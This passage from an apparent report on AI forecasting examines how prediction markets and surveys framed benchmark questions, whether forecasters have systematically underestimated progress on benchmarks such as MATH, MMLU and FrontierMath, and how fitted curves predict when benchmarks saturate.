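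Manifold's first market on the best FrontierMath score in 2025 had a top bracket of 30% to 100%. By the time traders put an 89% chance on that bracket, the market gave almost no information about where in that 70-point range the score would end up. Manifold said it didn't use 20 brackets from the start because that would have left too little trading in each.

The second version, which replaced one with too little detail at the top, had five brackets above 35% but only one below. In an autumn 2025 snapshot of the Manifold market, traders put 57% on that bottom bracket, so this version had too little detail in the range they thought most likely. They put 9% on the 40% to 45% bracket, which contained the eventual result of 40.7%.

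Hypermind's 2021 contest restricted forecasts differently, by capping the standard deviation (a measure of spread) on some questions. On a bell-shaped curve, the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the median. The MMLU result was 10.4 points above the median forecast, so it would have been at or below the 95th percentile only if the standard deviation had been at least 6.3 points.

In notes on the MMLU question, Lifland asked, "Why is the max SD so low???" Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that, with a more flexible interface, the result would have fallen within the 90% range of Lifland's own forecast.

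Raising the cap would not have been enough for MATH. The result was 37.6 points above the median forecast of 12.7%, so a bell curve would have needed a standard deviation of about 23 points to include it, and would then have put 29% probability on scores below zero. A forecaster who expects slow progress but sees some chance of a breakthrough needs a mixture of two curves, one around 12% and another much higher. Metaculus allowed such mixtures, and Lifland would probably have given high scores more weight with one.

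Questions about dates can have the same fault. Manifold's question *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, about SWE-bench Verified, lists every year from 2025 to 2032 but no option for later or never, so someone who thinks faulty tasks make 95% unreachable has no answer to choose. Traders put 82% on 2026.

### Badly spaced dates and thresholds

A benchmark can go from very low scores to saturation between two dates in a forecasting survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score was 40.7% on the first date and reached 94% more than a year before the second. The panel therefore made no direct forecast for the year when most of the rise happened. A tournament with questions only about 2024 and 2030 would leave a larger gap, long enough for a typical recent benchmark to appear and saturate.

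Manifold's question about a 95% score on Humanity's Last Exam has one-year brackets up to the start of 2030, followed by a single five-year bracket. Traders gave that last bracket a 28% chance, the highest of any, but their bets don't indicate which of the five years they had in mind. On Metaculus, forecasters expected QuALITY scores of 96.9% in 2030 and 99.1% in 2040. The two forecasts are only 2.2 points apart because forecasters expected most of the progress to happen by 2030.

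Thresholds can also be too close together. One result from Devin passed both the 4% and 8% thresholds on SWE-bench, so the second gave no extra information. The 80% and 85% thresholds on FrontierMath are 0.35 apart in log-odds, which is less than three months of progress at the typical recent pace. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, which passes both.

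The gap in difficulty between two tasks is harder to judge when the tasks have no score. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to make a coherent four-minute video by the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it could make a film of over ten minutes that resembled a film-festival entry. In an August review, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra decided that these tasks were too close in difficulty. Making one coherent scene might be most of the difficulty of the longer film, so a system that could make the short video might soon be able to make the film. Cotra's two planning tasks were further apart. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, but it was clearly far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

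### Thresholds above the ceiling

Question writers can also choose a threshold that no system can reach by answering correctly. Traders in the 85% FrontierMath market discussed error rates of 5% and 10%, which would have left 85% difficult but possible. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. If a third of the answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67% on the original benchmark.

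The Metaculus question on whether AI would exceed 85% before 2026 was then almost certain to resolve No, however good AI became at mathematics. It attracted 293 forecasters.

The errors may also have misled people about the models' abilities. Several comments in Manifold's markets cited a "wall" at around 70%, based on Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. That estimate, for the models of autumn 2025, is close to the 67% that the errors imply, so mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the apparent limit.

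The rules of the two Manifold markets for 2026 accept only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds new problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five. If the corrected version counts as the original, Claude Fable 5's score of 87% settled both markets. If it doesn't, both thresholds are probably impossible to reach.

On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast can depend on a small difference in the estimated share of faulty tasks. A trader in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* thought the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but not if 7% were. The original SWE-bench had more serious problems, and OpenAI warned that some of its tasks might be impossible to solve. Traders still gave an 89% chance of a 95% score on it by the end of 2027.

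### When one day decides the answer

Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the last day of the first round of Hypermind's contest. Suppose a forecaster had answered a yes-or-no question by giving a 3% chance that the best score would pass 20% by that date. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the answer would have been No and the forecaster's logarithmic score would have been −0.03, close to the maximum of zero. With the actual deadline, it would have been −3.5. A single result like this is poor evidence about the forecaster's skill, because it depended on the release date of one paper.

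The same thing happened on a smaller scale with GPQA. *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) opened on Metaculus in March with a deadline of 31 December. It resolved at 87.7%, the score OpenAI had announced for o3 less than two weeks before the deadline. If the deadline had been in mid-December, the result would have been about ten points lower.

The final median forecast was 87.6%, but people could revise their answers after the announcement. The forecasts from 27 March, three days after the question opened, are a much better test of foresight, and Metaculus recorded them for separate scoring.

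### What an easy threshold costs

We learn little about AI or forecasters from an easy threshold. Traders gave the 10% threshold on Humanity's Last Exam a 98.9% chance of being passed, so the expected information in the answer was only 0.09 bits. They gave the 50% threshold in the same series a 55% chance, which made the expected information 0.99 bits, about eleven times as much.

Almost every threshold on the SWE-bench ladder looked easy to traders in a later snapshot, when they gave all nine thresholds from 32% to 90% a chance of between 93% and 97%. Some of the prices were logically inconsistent. For example, a score of 60% had a 97% chance and a score of 50% only 95%, although any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%. Traders had little to gain from correcting such small differences, so the prices gave almost no information about how far scores would rise.

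Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* lists a similar series of thresholds for Claude's score on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of June 2026. Traders gave Claude a 100% chance of reaching 30% and 35%, a 23% chance of reaching 45% and a 4% chance of reaching 55%, so only the 45% threshold was still in serious doubt.

An early pass also leaves nothing to forecast for the rest of the question's term, because later results can't change the answer. The 4% and 8% thresholds on SWE-bench had nearly four years left when Devin passed them, and the 30% threshold on FrontierMath had 11 months left when o3-mini passed it.

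## Is progress systematically underpredicted, or are the misses better remembered?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low about twice as often as too high. The imbalance comes from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, mostly for MATH and MMLU. Later forecasts, for the end of 2025, were too high at least as often as too low. A lasting bias toward low forecasts is plausible, especially for forecasts several years ahead, but the record is too short and repetitive to prove one.

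The table below sorts 48 forecasts by the direction of their error. Each forecast is one person's or group's central estimate for one benchmark on one date, and a number in brackets shows how many dates an entry covers. "Close" means within a percentage point, or within 0.05 on RE-Bench. XPT is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Forecasts | Too low | Close | Too high | Already too low, for 2026 or later |
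|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH (4), MMLU, Something Something v2 | – | CIFAR-10, altered images | – |
| Samotsvety | – | – | – | MATH |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MATH, MMLU | – | – | – |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU | – | MATH | – |
| Metaculus, 2022 | MMLU (2), MATH for 2025 | – | MATH for 2023, QuALITY | – |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | – | – | – |
| XPT experts, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | – | – | – |
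| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified | – |
| Cotra for 2025 | FrontierMath | – | The survey's four other benchmarks | – |
| Metaculus for 2025 | – | – | FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified | – |
| Manifold | FrontierMath for 2025 | – | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, date of 80% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath | – | – | FrontierMath (2), LiveCodeBench Pro (2) |
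| LEAP public, 2025 | FrontierMath | – | – | FrontierMath (2) |
| Todd, 2025 | – | – | – | LiveCodeBench Pro |
| Cotra, January 2026 | – | – | – | FrontierMath |

The table leaves out Metaculus' MATH forecast for June 2024, because people disagree about which score counts, and Todd's FrontierMath forecast, because its date is uncertain. It also leaves out forecasts that people could still revise when the answer was nearly known.

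Of the forecasts for dates before 2026, 24 were too low, 12 were too high and two were close. The ten forecasts in the last column have to stay separate. A best score never falls, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026 but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Including those ten would raise the number of low forecasts from 24 to 34 and leave the number of high ones at 12, partly because of this difference in timing.

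Of the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, 18 were too low and four were too high. Fifteen of those 18 were about MATH and MMLU. Of the later forecasts, all for the end of 2025, six were too low, eight were too high and two were close. Four of the eight that were too high were Cotra's, and excluding all of Cotra's forecasts leaves five too low and four too high.

### The case for a real bias

The best argument that progress is systematically underpredicted is that very different groups made the same error. Hypermind's contestants, Samotsvety's forecasters and the XPT's experts and superforecasters all expected too little progress on MATH. Three years later, when the history of the MATH benchmark was well known, the LEAP panel's experts and members of the public also underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

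The errors also grew with the length of the forecast, as they did in LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts. If the errors were only bad luck, long forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, but very few have been too high.

Todd's mistake of judging progress in percentage points is also a plausible cause of underprediction. Suppose a benchmark's best score starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by 1.7 a year, the typical pace on recent benchmarks. The score will be 10% after one year, 38% after two, 77% after three and 95% after four. A forecaster who looks at raw percentages sees a gain of eight points in the first year, adds another eight, and predicts 18% for the second year, which is 20 points too low. A year later, the same method adds 28 points to 38% and predicts 66%, which is 11 points too low.

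But once the score has risen from 38% to 77%, adding another 39 points gives an impossible 116%. If people reason this way, we would expect them to predict too little progress when scores are low and too much when scores are already high.

The record fits this idea only in part. Forecasts that started from a MATH score of about 7% were far too low, and two of the three made after the score reached 50% were slightly too high for the following year. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from scores of 55% or more and were also too high. But Manifold traders overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam too, where the starting score was 8.8%. They thought a score of 50% by the end of 2025 was slightly more likely than not, and the best score was 38%.

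### The case for selective memory

A forecast that is too low becomes news on the day a model beats it, often in the same week as a striking product launch. A forecast that is too high gets no attention until its deadline, and then the only news is that a score stayed below some number. An accurate median forecast gives people even less to write about. The AI Digest survey's forecast of 1.1 for RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, is much less famous than Hypermind's forecast for MATH.

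Selective reporting can distort the record a great deal. Suppose ten forecasts are too low and ten are too high. If people write up 80% of the low ones and 20% of the high ones, readers will see eight underestimates and two overestimates. The table above has the same weakness, since it contains only forecasts that somebody published and later compared with a result.

Forecasts on hard new benchmarks can also be too low by much more than they can be too high, so people who remember only the big misses will remember almost nothing but underestimates. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the best score was about 7%. Because the best score can't fall, their forecast could be at most six points too high, but it could be up to 87 points too low. Even if their median was equally likely to be too high or too low, any error of more than six points would have been an underestimate.

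Two less famous sets of forecasts show no bias towards predicting slow progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus also ran a smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved by 2023 showed no bias in either direction.

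### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The best evidence comes from a tournament whose organisers chose the questions before anyone knew which results would be surprising. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with prizes for accuracy. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto compared the results with Metaculus' combined forecast at the time each question closed.

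The questions covered four subjects:

- the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips
- the number of new papers in particular fields of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Prieto's test uses the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the distributions are accurate, these percentiles should be spread uniformly from 0 to 100. If forecasters underestimate progress, too many outcomes fall at high percentiles. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

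A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the actual percentiles and the uniform pattern. With 69 independent outcomes, the gap must be about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The test would therefore detect a bias if 67% of outcomes fell above the median, but might miss one if only 60% did.

Across all 69 questions, the test found no evidence of bias. The picture changed when Prieto separated the four subjects:

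| Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Progress overestimated |
| Number of papers | Growth overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

The errors had cancelled out in the combined test, but in a regression, outcomes on benchmark questions fell at significantly higher percentiles than outcomes in each of the other subjects (p < 0.01). This is good evidence that forecasters treated benchmarks differently from other measures of progress, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate benchmarks.

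The main reason for doubt is the small number of questions. If the 69 questions were split evenly among the subjects, each would have about 17. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the average percentile of 17 independent outcomes would usually fall between 36 and 64. Questions on related benchmarks are not independent, so the true range is wider. Another 42 questions had not resolved unambiguously and could change the result.

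A Metaculus employee asked whether the pattern might be a statistical accident. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought forecasters had probably started to correct for it.

The overestimates are also open to doubt. The biggest errors on computing power came from a jump in graphics-card prices, probably due to shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. One set of questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

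Unlike the surprise on MATH, none of the biggest surprises came from a last-minute result. Accuracy was poor overall. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than one that spread its probability evenly over the range, but the average log score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Part of this gap may be because many of the tournament's questions closed over a year before they resolved. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, but every question had at least 25, and extra people may add little beyond that.

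### How much are correlated misses worth?

If forecasts had no bias and their errors were independent, a count as lopsided as 24 too low and 12 too high would occur about 3% of the time. But the errors are not independent, because two models account for six of the 24 underestimates. Google's Minerva beat three of Hypermind's four MATH forecasts (2022, 2023 and 2024), and GPT-4 beat the June 2023 MMLU forecasts from Hypermind, Steinhardt and Metaculus.

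New methods can raise several benchmark scores at once, as reasoning training did for OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who didn't expect reasoning models could have underestimated all five scores for that one reason.

Suppose progress is faster than expected in half of all years and slower in the other half. Each forecast has an 80% chance of being too low in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow year. Overall, that gives each forecast a 50% chance of being too low, so forecasters have no bias in the long run. The table compares ten forecasts for the same year with ten unrelated forecasts.

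| Result | Ten unrelated forecasts | Ten forecasts for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| All ten too low | 0.1% | 5% |
| Eight or more too low | 5% | 34% |

Ten misses out of ten would be overwhelming evidence of bias if the forecasts were unrelated, but only moderate evidence if they all concern the same year. Eight misses out of ten would be unremarkable.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts carry roughly the weight of

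n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation in the example is 0.36, so ten forecasts are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.36), or 2.4. Collecting more forecasts for the same year hardly helps. A hundred would be worth 2.7, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.36, or 2.8.

The actual correlation between forecast errors is unknown. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on Cybench and OSWorld, so common causes don't fully determine the errors. But forecasters share information, as the XPT's participants did, which makes their errors more alike.

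Another way to reduce the repetition is to count each benchmark once, by the direction in which most of its forecasts for dates before 2026 were wrong. Forecasts were mostly too low for five benchmarks (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, FrontierMath and Something Something v2), mostly too high for four (SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the altered CIFAR-10 images), and evenly split for Cybench and OSWorld. This count is nearly balanced, but it ignores the size of the errors, and the largest ones were underestimates.

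### Bias and overconfidence

A biased forecaster misses in the same direction too often, while an overconfident one gives ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside them too often on either side. Someone whose outcomes fall at the 70th, 75th, 80th and 85th percentiles of their forecasts may be biased but not overconfident. Outcomes at the 1st, 99th, 2nd and 98th percentiles show overconfidence without bias. Forecasters can correct bias by moving the whole distribution and overconfidence by widening it.

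In the XPT, results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were all above the median forecast but below the 95th percentile, which looks like a bias toward low forecasts without much overconfidence. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, did find overconfidence when he asked people to forecast AI progress and their ranges were too narrow. His finding doesn't support the idea that progress beats expectations, since ranges that are too narrow also miss outcomes that are lower than expected.

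Prieto found signs of overconfidence in forecasts that were too high. If the forecast distributions were accurate, only one in five of the outcomes below the median should also fall below the 10th percentile. In the Metaculus tournament, more than half did. Respondents to the AI Digest survey did much better, since their ranges for benchmark scores were about the right width.

#### A million forecasts

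*The knowability of the future*, a much larger study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (PNAS, 2026), suggests that forecasters often expect too much from technology. It tested about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over ten years and were made from a few hours to several years ahead.

Overall, events given a 70% probability, for example, happened about 70% of the time. But forecasters overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of election events, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). These opposite errors partly cancel out in the overall result, as they did in the combined result of the Metaculus tournament.

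The finding on technology is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate progress. It is much weaker evidence about benchmarks, which can be only a small part of a category that covers all technology. If 1,000 of the million forecasts were about benchmarks and each was 20 percentage points too low, the average over all the forecasts would change by only 0.02 points.

The direction of the error may also depend on the type of question. Many yes-or-no questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. A forecaster can overestimate the probability of product launches and company deals and still set the median for test scores too low.

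Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good calibration is also a low standard. In a sport without draws, someone who gives every team a 50% chance of winning will be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the two teams wins each game, but their forecasts will be useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), because it also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

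### Does faster progress on benchmarks mean faster progress in practice?

Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were also wrong in both directions. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, but about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. The median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure.

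An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error, as it did for some benchmarks. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, a total that used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

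The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. If those probabilities were right, all three would rise about one time in nine even if the ratings were unrelated, so the result is only weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risks.

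*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument that benchmarks exaggerate practical progress. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI completes tasks inside their companies. Naam compared this data with time horizons at 80% reliability, estimated from Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

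The gap was larger for the best models. Naam's benchmark-based estimate of the time horizon for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

Naam blames the choice of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours well-specified problems over the messier work people do in their jobs. METR's finding that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement supports this explanation.

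The size of the gap is less certain because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR's own result in November was 27 hours, but that is the length of tasks that models complete only half the time. On METR's tasks, doubling the length typically multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, so 27 hours at 50% reliability implies about five hours at 80%. That is still about 26 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but far less than 133 times.

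Impossible tasks might explain more of it. If 15% of a company's internal tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. This would make its time horizon about five times shorter, by the same rule of thumb. Naam's critics raised the problem of impossible tasks, and suggested that Epoch's index is the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published similar data in the same detail.

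Even if Naam is right, forecasts of benchmark scores may be too low. A person can underestimate progress on FrontierMath and still expect too much from a model that does well on it. Prieto saw a similar pattern in 2023, with surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks and slower growth in other measures. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue since then doesn't fit that pattern.

### What would a fair test need?

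A fair test would choose benchmarks by a fixed rule, such as a random sample of those released in a given year. This would include obscure benchmarks and prevent question writers from picking those they expect to produce exciting results. Forecasters would give full probability distributions on a set day, using the same up-to-date starting scores. The organisers would fix the version of each benchmark and the rules for acceptable scores in advance, then publish every result after its deadline, including unremarkable ones.

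The test would also take many years. If the true chance that a forecast is too low is 65%, the test would need about 85 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If forecasts for the same year are as closely related as in the example above, each year provides the equivalent of fewer than three independent forecasts, so the test would take about 30 years.

A very strong bias would be much easier to detect. If 90% of forecasts were too low, about ten independent forecasts, or roughly four years of results, would be enough to show it. The contests and surveys since 2021 cover about that much time, and they don't show a bias that strong in forecasts one year ahead. Forecasts of three years or more would each take much longer to check, unless a model beats them early.

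## Can the date of saturation be predicted?

Statistical models can give a rough date once scores on a benchmark have begun to rise, but the date may be wrong by a year. They are much less reliable while scores are still near zero. All of them fit a curve to past results and extend it, so none can predict a new training method.

### Six ways to fit a curve

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods. The two simplest take an input x, either a model's release date or the computing power that went into its training, and fit a logistic curve directly to the benchmark scores:

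score = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The fit uses only record-setting models, because the aim is to predict the best score and not the average one.

The other four methods go through a measure of general ability, z. A straight line predicts the ability from the input, and a logistic curve turns the ability into a score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f)

One measure of ability is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Weak and strong models should follow the same relationship, so the logistic curve can be fitted to every model with a score. This helps because few models set records.

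To test the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) across six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Measure of ability | From release date | From training compute |
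|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Some of the test periods lasted only two months. At the typical recent pace of 1.7 a year in log-odds, a best score rises by at most about 7 points in two months, so an error of 8 to 10 points is large for a period that short. Such short tests also provide little evidence about how accurate forecasts are a year ahead.

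Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings for their real forecasts, although PC-1 had done slightly better. Developers now rarely disclose training compute, and many leading models lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026 and came in two versions. One assumed a simple agent program with no special tuning, and the other also used the best public results, which often came from software built around the benchmark. The table compares both with the median forecast in the AI Digest survey, made at about the same time, and with the results Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025.

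| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public results | AI Digest median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curves did about as well as the human forecasters on the first two benchmarks but much worse on RE-Bench, where they were fitted to scores from only eight models. METR had made little effort to get the best performance from those models.

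On SWE-bench Verified, one forecast was too high and the other was probably far too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple agent and 62% with the best public software, and the two forecast curves still had a gap of that size in 2026. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a different simple agent, only four points below its score in Anthropic's own setup, so newer models seem to need much less help from specialised software.

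Pimpale and colleagues also predicted dates, based on the best public results where they had them:

| Threshold | Central date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Passed by early April 2026 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Passed in early 2026 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Passed by the end of 2025 |

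The predicted date for SWE-bench Verified was about right, since Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% in early April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Models passed the Cybench threshold before its interval began. The RE-Bench interval contained the result, but it was nearly eight years wide. All the distributions had a longer tail on the late side, yet models passed two of the three thresholds about a year early.

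### Forecasting from pooled ability

The Rosetta Stone model of Ho and colleagues puts AI systems and benchmarks on one scale. The ability of the best systems rises by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. To forecast scores on a benchmark, we can extend that trend and put the predicted ability into the model's formula for scores.

Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.0 and a steepness of 4. GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, would score about 20%. A score of 90% requires an ability of 3.55, which is 0.9 units higher. At the estimated growth rate, models would reach it in 20 months. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a range of 16 to 24 months. The true uncertainty is larger, because the difficulty is also an estimate. If that estimate were 0.2 units too high, models would reach 90% about four months earlier.

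Ho and colleagues tested the straight line by extending it from the data available at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They had deliberately chosen a date that would make prediction difficult, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging given that difficulty, though one year is a short test.

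METR's time horizons also provide a check on the growth rate. At that rate, horizons become about 7.6 times as long each year, so they would have grown from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 to 29 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours that month. The close match is partly luck, because METR had switched to harder tasks.

#### How soon would a change of pace show up?

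In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected the change within two to three months, provided that it affected all models and the scores were only moderately noisy. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speedup, whether twofold, fourfold or eightfold, made surprisingly little difference.

The drawback is the 38% rate of false alarms. If the pace doubled in one year out of five, a method that caught every doubling would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones over 100 years. The method would also have narrowly missed the real acceleration of spring 2024, because it measured that acceleration as 1.95-fold and the threshold for an alarm was 2.

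### Which curve fits best?

Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five benchmarks. The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped, but the Gompertz is steepest at 37% of its height instead of 50% and approaches its ceiling more slowly. The table gives each fit's AIC, which falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little.

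| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | – |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | – |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The data clearly favour a straight line on MATH and an S-shape on GPQA Diamond. No shape is strongly favoured on the other three benchmarks, and the two S-shapes can't be clearly distinguished on any of the five. Even these results overstate the case for the S-shapes, which have four parameters to the line's two. With the usual correction for small samples, the straight line would also rank first on MMLU and HumanEval. A straight line can't be right for long because it would soon pass 100%, so these results mainly show that seven to ten points are too few to identify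 a shape.

The choice of curve still affects the forecast. If a benchmark's best score is 20% today and 50% a year from now, and its ceiling is 100%, a straight line reaches 90% in month 28, a logistic curve in month 31 and a Gompertz curve in month 39.

#### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

Early on, a logistic curve with a ceiling L, a growth rate k and a midpoint at time m is almost an exponential:

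score ≈ L × e^(k(t − m))

A higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out in this expression, so doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by ln 2 / k leaves the early scores nearly unchanged. Both curves below have a growth rate of 2 per year.

| Years since release | Ceiling 50%, midpoint at 2.00 years | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at 2.35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
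| 1 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 44.0% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 96.5% |

After a year and a half, the curves are only two points apart. On a test with 300 problems, that is about one standard error, so a forecaster could not tell from the scores whether the benchmark would stall at 50% or saturate. Forecasters can measure the ceiling only once growth has visibly slowed, and by then much of the climb is over. Before then, an audit of the questions is a better guide to the ceiling than a fitted curve.

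### Exponential or S-shaped growth?

Time horizons have no upper limit of 100%, so people disagree about whether they will level off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which means exponential growth, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). METR's researchers considered S-shaped curves but rejected them. The line explained at least 96% of the variation with two parameters, and they had data on only 12 leading models, so a more flexible curve would probably have fitted noise. They also argued that the start of an S-curve looks exponential, which makes it "essentially impossible to predict" when a plateau will come.

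Ge and colleagues replied that an S-curve fitted the data better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, so a 50% error counts as much on a two-second task as on a two-hour one. The comparison measures errors in minutes, so the errors on the few newest models outweigh all the rest, and an exponential fitted to logarithms is bound to look worse.

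The paper's more detailed model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning. It put the fastest growth in basic ability in November 2024 and in reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened, so it was hard to test before then. METR's long-run trend, extended from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, gives about 13 hours for November 2026. The measured figure was 27 hours, about twice that, on harder tasks, so progress was faster than even the exponential trend. A later version of the paper, *Position*, nevertheless drops the question mark from the title and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

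#### How long should a trend last?

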